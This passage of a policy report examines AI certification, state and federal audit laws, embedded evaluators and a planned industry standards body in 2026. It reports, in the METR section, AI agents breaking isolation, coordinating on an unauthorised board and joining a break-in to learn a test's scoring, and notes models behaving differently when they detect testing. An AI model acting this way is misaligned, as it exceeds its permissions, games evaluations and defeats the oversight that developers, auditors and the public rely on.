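| Assessor's commercial interest | Fees from the applicant | Fees, and AIUC's insurance sales | Sales of joint products |
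| Repeat checks | Yearly | Tests every quarter, audit every year | No schedule reported |

Other technology companies are recruiting partners before they have a standard to certify against. Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative on 17 November with more than 40 organisations. Others are invited to sign up on a web page, so participation is for now closer to signing a pledge than to passing an audit. The participants intend to develop open standards that would let a customer reconstruct what an agent did and verify it independently.

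### What the public can see, and who has lost a certificate

No company appears to have publicly lost an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate for misconduct. This is only weak evidence that all holders behave well, because both schemes are young and most of their findings are private.

The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and lets certified companies display its trustmark on the Alliance's public registry. Customers can see the mark but have to ask the vendor for the latest test results. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor gives its report to the company, and nearly everything else it learns is confidential.

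Accreditation bodies are more open about the certifiers they oversee. ANAB's record of withdrawn accreditations has more than 70 entries since 2020, nearly all marked "voluntary", often because another company bought the certifier. Only one, from 2023, mentions a failure to meet requirements. By the end of July 2026, no entry named ISO/IEC 42001, although some certifiers had given up every accreditation they held.

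In Britain, UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026) lists 21 withdrawals imposed in the year to 24 September. Most involved laboratories and inspection bodies, but one involved a certifier of management systems. UKAS had also suspended another such certifier in February. The list does not show whether either certified AI management systems.

These records cover certifiers, and there is no similar public list of companies that have lost an AI certificate. Under the ISO rules, a customer who suspects that a supplier's certificate is no longer valid can ask the certifier, which must disclose the certificate's status. In exceptional cases, such as for security reasons, the supplier can ask the certifier to restrict that information.

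## Outside auditors and evaluators, 2025 to 2026

To verify that a frontier developer keeps the promises in its safety framework, someone must compare the framework with the company's models, records and daily work, and be free to report failures. A certificate for the company's management system doesn't establish whether it keeps those promises. Few governments employ enough people who could do this checking, so American lawmakers have turned to private verifiers. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI companies and when a developer must hire an auditor.

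### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an influential version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It develops an earlier proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

In a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to choose the methods. Each AI company buys regulation from one of them. The private regulator turns the government's goals into technical requirements, checks whether its customers meet them and penalises those that don't. A goal can be numerical, such as a minimum level of consumer access to credit, or as broad as public confidence in road safety.

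Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator. To get and keep a licence, a private regulator has to show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government sets. Regulators can then compete on price and ingenuity, but not by being lax.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of its main inspirations and expresses the hope that such competition will uncover new ways to govern. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more regulatory work, which would help with the shortage of experts.

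All this depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is doing badly. That is feasible for road safety, because crashes happen every day, but catastrophes are too rare to help much. Suppose a careful regulator's clients each have a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe per year, and a careless one's clients each have a 2 percent chance. If each regulator has five clients for five years, the careful one has a 98 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one still has a 60 percent chance. A government that judged them by results would usually renew both licences. It could learn more from near misses, if companies reported them. Otherwise it has to judge the regulators' methods, which takes some of the expertise it was hoping to get from them.

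### Access and confidence

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deception. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

Suppose a developer's framework requires its safety team to approve every large training run. An auditor who relies on the company can read the procedure and a few signed approvals. An auditor with wider access can compare the approvals with the engineers' list of training runs, and may find two that nobody approved. But if the company has removed those runs from the list, the auditor needs a source that the company can't edit, perhaps usage records from an outside data centre. The auditor can be more confident with each step, but the company has to give up more control over what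 the auditor sees.

Auditors can't obtain this access just by being skilled. They need a contract or a law that gives it to them.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois was the first US state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

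The Senate text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a company choose its own auditor without official approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

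The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, such as the requirement to follow its own published framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. This is mostly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. However, if the company significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

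The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not expressly mention interviews or computer systems. If a company refused to let an auditor interview its engineers, the auditor would have to argue that "materials" includes interviews.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

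An audit that finds problems carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and negligible for the largest companies, which may worry more about the published report.

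### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors more than developers. One, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations designated by the state. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing them.

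Applicants will have to demonstrate their expertise and disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, considering factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

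The agency will consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies therefore help write the rules for verifiers, but the agency decides who qualifies.

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary in a press release. A designated verifier reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company. A developer that fails an assessment faces no penalty under this law.

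A developer might still pay for an audit because of a clause that makes audits done to one of the identified standards relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits claiming that its AI caused harm. Companies that expect to do well in an audit have the most reason to commission one. If enough of them do, juries and insurers may start to wonder why the others haven't.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the agency specified information and pay an annual fee. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants are exempt from some of the rules because the state's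 accountancy board already oversees them.

An auditor may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final digest mentions no waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommended cooling-off periods to address this problem.

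### The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits and license some auditors. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Like the Illinois law, the bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sets two further thresholds, both measured over the previous three years:

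- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual compliance audit, on terms close to those in Illinois but with access to staff and systems spelled out.
- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would need the same audit, and would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessments.

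A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would prescribe and check corrective action. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

The verifier would go further than an Illinois auditor by judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion. A verifier could reject that arithmetic, but the bill doesn't specify how to value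 lives or whose estimate of the benefits to use. The most detailed estimate will usually come from the developer, which has the strongest incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which advocates independent verification, also argues that AI develops too fast for fixed rules. He wants competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

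The licence would provide much of that accountability. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had assessed turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but they may also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

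The bill would protect a verifier from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. A victim could win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess models that could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the bill would also protect verifiers that were careless.

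### After a bad assessment

Under the House bill, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to address any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to assess whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send that assessment to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, though not necessarily the assessment.

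If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was wrong, the verifier would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's results.

A developer that refused access, missed a deadline or misled the Under Secretary could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill does not itself require the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. A developer could reply on time that it disagreed, receive a strongly critical opinion and continue without making the corrections, unless the Under Secretary's later regulations required them.

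The government would have a much stronger power in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could cost $10 million a day. The emergency power would not apply to a developer whose safeguards are plainly inadequate but whose model poses no imminent danger.

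| Law | Companies covered | Approval of the auditor | Publication | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None | Summary and redacted report | Possible lawsuit and penalty |
| California SB 813 | None that do not volunteer | State designation | Criteria for verifiers, not audit results | None under this law |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Compulsory registration | Information about each auditor | Removal from the register for an auditor's own misconduct |
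| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Large developers | None | Summary and redacted report | Possible lawsuit and daily penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment (proposed) | Very large developers | Federal licence | Summary and redacted report | A written response, and possible suspension if danger is imminent |

According to Trahan's summary, the bill would override closely related state laws, including the Illinois law. If Congress passed the bill, federal audits would probably replace the Illinois ones. The Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits.

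### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed third-party evaluators, which none of these laws expressly requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies do this. Anthropic committed to do so without waiting for the others, and to give the evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match this. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

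An evaluator who works permanently inside a developer can ask about a decision while the people who made it still remember why, whereas an annual auditor may find only a cleaned-up written account. The resident evaluator could also notice that the safety team had stopped attending a meeting, which no document request would reveal.

But "employee-level" access is a vague measure, because employees' permissions vary. A recruiter and a security engineer have very different permissions, and a well-run developer doesn't let most employees touch its model weights. An evaluator would need the same kind of access as the staff who run training and safety tests, including access to models that the company uses only internally. The right to publish matters just as much, because employees normally owe their employer confidentiality, and an evaluator on the same terms couldn't tell anyone outside the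 company what they found.

A promise to admit evaluators is still a self-declared commitment. Outsiders can confirm that a company has kept it once they know who the evaluators are, what they can see and report under their contract, and whether the company can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how outsiders can help explain an incident. On 26 August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the motive.

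METR called its investigation brief. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so an outside inquiry into their role had at most 37 days before publication. One person reading a message a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages. Any team on that schedule has to divide the work, take samples or search with software, and each method can miss a rare but important exchange. METR was suitably cautious in saying only what the motive seemed to be.

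METR had no legal right to OpenAI's records, so its access depended on the company's agreement. An investigator in that position can't easily insist on seeing a file the company hasn't mentioned. The inquiry also focused on the agents' conduct, whereas a full audit would also examine why OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own test until a week later, and whether managers had ignored earlier warnings.

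The FRONTIER Act would give such an inquiry a stronger legal basis. It defines critical safety incidents to include loss of control of a model even if nobody is killed or injured, whereas Illinois requires death or injury for that category. If the break-in counted as a critical safety incident under the Act, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an investigation by a licensed verifier with a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

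### Auditors who depend on their clients

The Illinois law, the federal bill and SB 813 all let a developer pay the people who examine it. They forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor still has an interest in being rehired. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements, and the alternatives, in an appendix.

The threat of losing a licence deters lenient reports most when a verifier has many clients. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients of equal value and will certainly lose one if it writes a harsh report. If a lenient report would lead it to lose its licence, and so all *n* clients, with probability *p*, it expects to lose less by being lenient whenever *p* is less than 1/*n*. With ten clients, a 10 percent chance of losing the licence is enough to keep the verifier honest. With two clients, the chance must be 50 percent, and a verifier with only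 one client loses nothing extra by being lenient. Few companies are large enough to need a licensed verifier under the federal bill, so most verifiers would have few of these clients.

An honest verifier is also less likely to lose work if the developer can't switch to a more lenient one. The Under Secretary's power to have someone else repeat an assessment would help. A more thorough solution would have developers pay into a common fund and the regulator assign verifiers, but none of these laws requires this. Developers would object that they might be assigned an incompetent verifier, which is a reasonable concern while few firms have any experience with verification.

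### Scarce experts and guarded secrets

People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked for the companies that build them, so fewer of them qualify when a law defines independence more strictly. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract specialised work, such as work on biological weapons, but the verifier remains responsible for the result. Government auditors would report annually on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. The Act also delays the duty to retain a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for clients. Illinois has no such delay, so its developers will have to choose from whichever auditors are available on 1 January 2028.

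Some technical problems will remain even with more auditors. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so even a skilled evaluator with good access may see better behaviour than users will.

A careless or dishonest auditor could leak a developer's model weights or trade secrets. Illinois lets developers guard against this by restricting note-taking and copying and by requiring auditors to work on the premises. But an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company later disputes. The House bill has similar rules for its annual audits. It is stricter with companies when the auditor is a licensed verifier. Their restrictions must then be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier must describe any serious limit on its access in the report.

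Redactions cause a similar difficulty for readers. A company can remove details of how it prevents risks, which may be the part the auditor criticised. Under the federal bill, law enforcement officials could ask the Under Secretary to review an excessive redaction in a verifier's report, and the Under Secretary could read the full text before deciding. A customer or journalist who suspected that a company had hidden the worst finding could not request a review and would have to persuade one of those officials to do so.

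## Plans for an industry standards authority, July 2026 onward

In mid-2026, auditors usually compared a company's conduct with the company's own safety framework. That summer, the heads of the largest developers began to argue for a single body that would write common tests for their companies. By September, three of those companies were planning to create one themselves.

### The Hassabis proposal

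In April 2026, a contributor to Lawfare proposed a federally supervised AI equivalent of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Google included one, which it called a "FARO", in a policy framework in June. The best-known version came on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind.

Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above certain thresholds on them would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. The lab would submit each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test whether the model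 could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

Developers would help write the first tests, which the authority would revise perhaps every quarter. Later, the authority would write its own tests and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

At first, developers would submit models for testing voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

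Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige". A company would earn it by building a powerful model, so the title would be good evidence of technical ability. The body would only encourage safety practices such as vetting key staff, and until the tests became compulsory, customers could infer almost nothing from the title about how cautious a company was.

Demis Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" and had found officials receptive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stronger body, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day. The difference matters most during the voluntary phase of Hassabis's scheme, when a developer could release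 a model without review. Still, a compulsory test that didn't work would hold up safe models and let dangerous ones through, which is a reason to wait before requiring one.

### How the federal draft stalled

Within a week of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Technology executives had complained that the government was slowing the release of new models case by case, without settled rules. Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building.

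A compulsory regime would have reversed a decision made only in June 2026, when an executive order let developers share models with federal evaluators voluntarily. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly ruled out being read as authority for licensing or approval before release. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

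The fullest account of what happened next is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by an American technology news site. White House officials got as far as drafting an executive order for the new regulator, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

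Both opponents had commercial reasons to object. Meta might have had to submit its models, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that a strict regulator could slow down. Zuckerberg's stated argument is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This approach works fairly well when an unsafe product hurts the company's customers, who can sue or leave, but less well when it harms others, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

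On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis replied by recommending his July plan. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had originally wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They now planned to go ahead without it and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They may still want government involvement, since OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called for a federal regulator.

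### What SAFA would do

The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write common rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish account of the plan, adds that the rules could decide which incidents count as serious and what a company has to disclose. A good definition of a serious incident would include break-ins that injure nobody.

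SAFA would also turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into more precise requirements and help outside organisations test models before release. It would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation.

The authority is also meant to accredit auditors by setting the expertise, technical capacity and security they must have. Customers could then place more trust in claims that a model has passed an independent test. But accreditation would also give the audited companies influence over who audits them. In California a state agency will choose the verifiers, whereas at SAFA a body founded by three developers could choose them.

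The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but 李 reports that some group members doubted the center had the resources to keep up. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

The group was also discussing who should lead SAFA. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as almost anyone, but both would have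 conflicts of interest. METR might want SAFA's accreditation, and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, one of the companies SAFA would assess.

Membership rules were still undecided in September. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to run. SAFA's standards might cover these companies later if their models became capable enough.

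All three founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but according to 李, they wanted a body that had more power to act and could take part directly in testing. Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, so they may also have wanted to avoid a veto or a long argument.

### Whether SAFA has launched

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had, but no company or major news organisation seems to have confirmed this. The plan always allowed for a start in 2027, so the lack of news doesn't mean the companies have dropped it.

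Meanwhile, the same companies kept making other joint promises. The White House accord committed its signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That commitment overlaps with SAFA's job. OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security, and agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

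On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, an initiative of King Charles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not designed to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, backed the principles and said he would spend more time on policy.

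One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern.

### What would let it enforce a rule

Supporters of a FINRA for AI usually want a much stronger body than SAFA. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, quotes one supporter, Mark Thomas, who lists compulsory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto the body's actions. The rules would have the force of law. As reported, SAFA would have no agency above it, and no law would require companies to join.

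Because membership is voluntary, expulsion may be the most severe penalty SAFA could impose, and it alone would not deter a company that joined only to advertise its membership. It would be a stronger deterrent if, for example, an insurer refused to cover developers outside SAFA or a government bought models only from members. The published accounts of SAFA mention no such arrangement, and no power to expel members. Expelling a founder would also cost SAFA a third of its income if its three founders shared its costs equally. Hassabis's plan would not need a power to expel once its tests became compulsory, because a developer could not release a model in the United States if it failed them.

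The voting threshold could matter as much as the number of independent directors. Suppose SAFA had nine directors, three from the founders and six independents. If passing a rule took a simple majority, the founders would need two independents to help block it. If it took two-thirds, they would need only one. If it took three-quarters, or seven votes out of nine, the founders could block any rule by themselves.

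Even a good board may not be enough. In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy assessed the federal version of the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They note that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but that critics still worry that public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and drift from the public's priorities.

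They would therefore split the work among separate institutions. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies, which would instead pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, perhaps RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. SAFA might combine standards, accreditation and testing in one organisation.

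Hassabis thinks industry money is necessary because skilled staff and large-scale tests are expensive. His position is closer to that of Nguyen and colleagues than it looks, because writing a standard costs far less than running the tests, and a foundation or a government could plausibly pay for the writing. But Nguyen and colleagues don't name a funder, and any funder would have to be able to keep paying for years.

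Nguyen and colleagues' proposal on access would be easier for SAFA to adopt because it requires a contract rather than a law. At present a developer decides what an evaluator may see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They would have each company sign a multiyear agreement covering both its funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This arrangement would also put a great deal of sensitive material in one place, and they warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's top targets for spies. They want the body to decide in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

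Nguyen and colleagues also want SAFA to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than one version of a model at one point in time. But the chemical industry's process audits had no measurable effect on pollution, so SAFA would also need to check outcomes.

Legitimacy is harder to establish by contract. Lawfare reports that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats for those governments and for public interest groups.

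Government supervision would give SAFA more power but also make it slower and more open to legal challenge. Courts let private bodies help to regulate only if public officials keep the final say. According to a Cato Institute analysis, the more a private regulator can bind unwilling companies, the more supervision, fair procedure and review it needs. These requirements add the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) presents speed as one of the model's main attractions, arguing that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Morgan thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional, in which case a close copy could fail in court before it had disciplined any company. A purely voluntary SAFA would largely avoid this constitutional problem because it would not compel anyone to comply.

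### Entry costs for smaller and open-weight developers

SAFA's founders could base the rules on their existing practices, so competitors would have to catch up on paperwork as well as on models. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might also find it hard to take part in setting the standards.

Many of the costs would be similar for large and small companies. If outside tests, audits and better security cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. A 30-day review would also be harder on a start-up that depends on a single new model.

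A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and correct a weakness. Open-weight developers lose most of this control once the weights are public, and users can remove the safeguards. A rule that required every developer to monitor use after release would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, even if nobody intended that. A rule that limited how much harm a model could do would let developers choose their own methods, though some very capable open models might still fail it because of the risk they posed.

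To address the worry about entry, Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities without frontier models, let any organisation qualify by building a good enough model, and give open-source developers representatives on the board. The exemption would protect most small companies, but not one with a very capable model, because Hassabis's threshold depends on benchmark scores, whereas the Illinois law also has a revenue threshold. He has a point, since low revenue does not make a developer's model less dangerous. Fees proportional to revenue and the shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues propose could reduce the burden on small companies without lowering the standard.

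Under the SAFA planners' approach, Meta and many open-weight developers would avoid the cost of the first round, but they could then have little say in rules that might cover them later. The founders would have to compete against developers that bore none of that cost. In July, Kahn reported on the surprise success of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. SAFA would have no obvious way to make Moonshot submit a model. Founders facing such competition would be tempted to weaken their own rules.

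### What competition law allows

The companies behind SAFA are competitors, so any agreement between them must comply with the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Serious breaches can be crimes, and a business harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. The legal risk depends heavily on whether the companies agree to use a common test, shut out a competitor or slow AI development together.

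Shared standards are usually lawful. Courts judge them under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against any harm to competition, and a shared safety test has obvious benefits. The legal risk comes when competitors manipulate the process. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the leading steel producer could be liable under antitrust law. A similar case could follow if developers of closed models packed a SAFA committee to approve a test that open-weight models were bound to fail.

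Since 2004 a federal law has given extra antitrust protection to standards organisations that notify the government of their work. Courts must judge their standards under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body in which three developers made the decisions would have trouble meeting those conditions. The law protects only the organisation, so participating companies could still face triple damages.

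Expelling a member is not automatically illegal either. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply firm without a hearing. The Supreme Court said the firm would have to prove harm to competition unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Nobody now needs SAFA's approval to sell a model, so the legal risk of expulsion is probably low. If insurers and governments came to insist on membership, expulsion would become a much stronger sanction and carry much more legal risk, and SAFA would need published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal. An agreement among members to stop doing business with an outsider would be even riskier legally.

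An agreement to slow down together is the hardest to defend under antitrust law, because competitors who agree to limit output normally break the law whatever their reasons. If developers promised not to release any model until it passed a common safety test, a court might see the delay as a side effect of a reasonable standard. A promise not to train larger models for six months would look much more like a limit on output.

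A safety motive alone doesn't make an agreement to limit competition legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe come close to making the same argument. A court might be more sympathetic to a short pause over a specific danger revealed by tests, but none seems to have ruled on such a case.

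Judges also have reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

Developers have lawful ways to slow down. Each can pause on its own, as long as it has not agreed with the others to do so. They can jointly ask Congress or the president to order a pause, because courts generally protect joint lobbying. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, although a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit.

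Congress could exempt a supervised body from some of these rules, as it has partly done for stock exchanges. Even then, the body would have to treat companies fairly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that federal supervision did not excuse the exchange for making its members cut their wire connections to a Texas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. With a statute and a fair procedure, the body Hassabis proposed could order a slowdown on much firmer legal ground than SAFA could.

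## The White House accord, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the plan for SAFA, six technology companies signed a simpler promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump also signed the accord and called it "morally binding".

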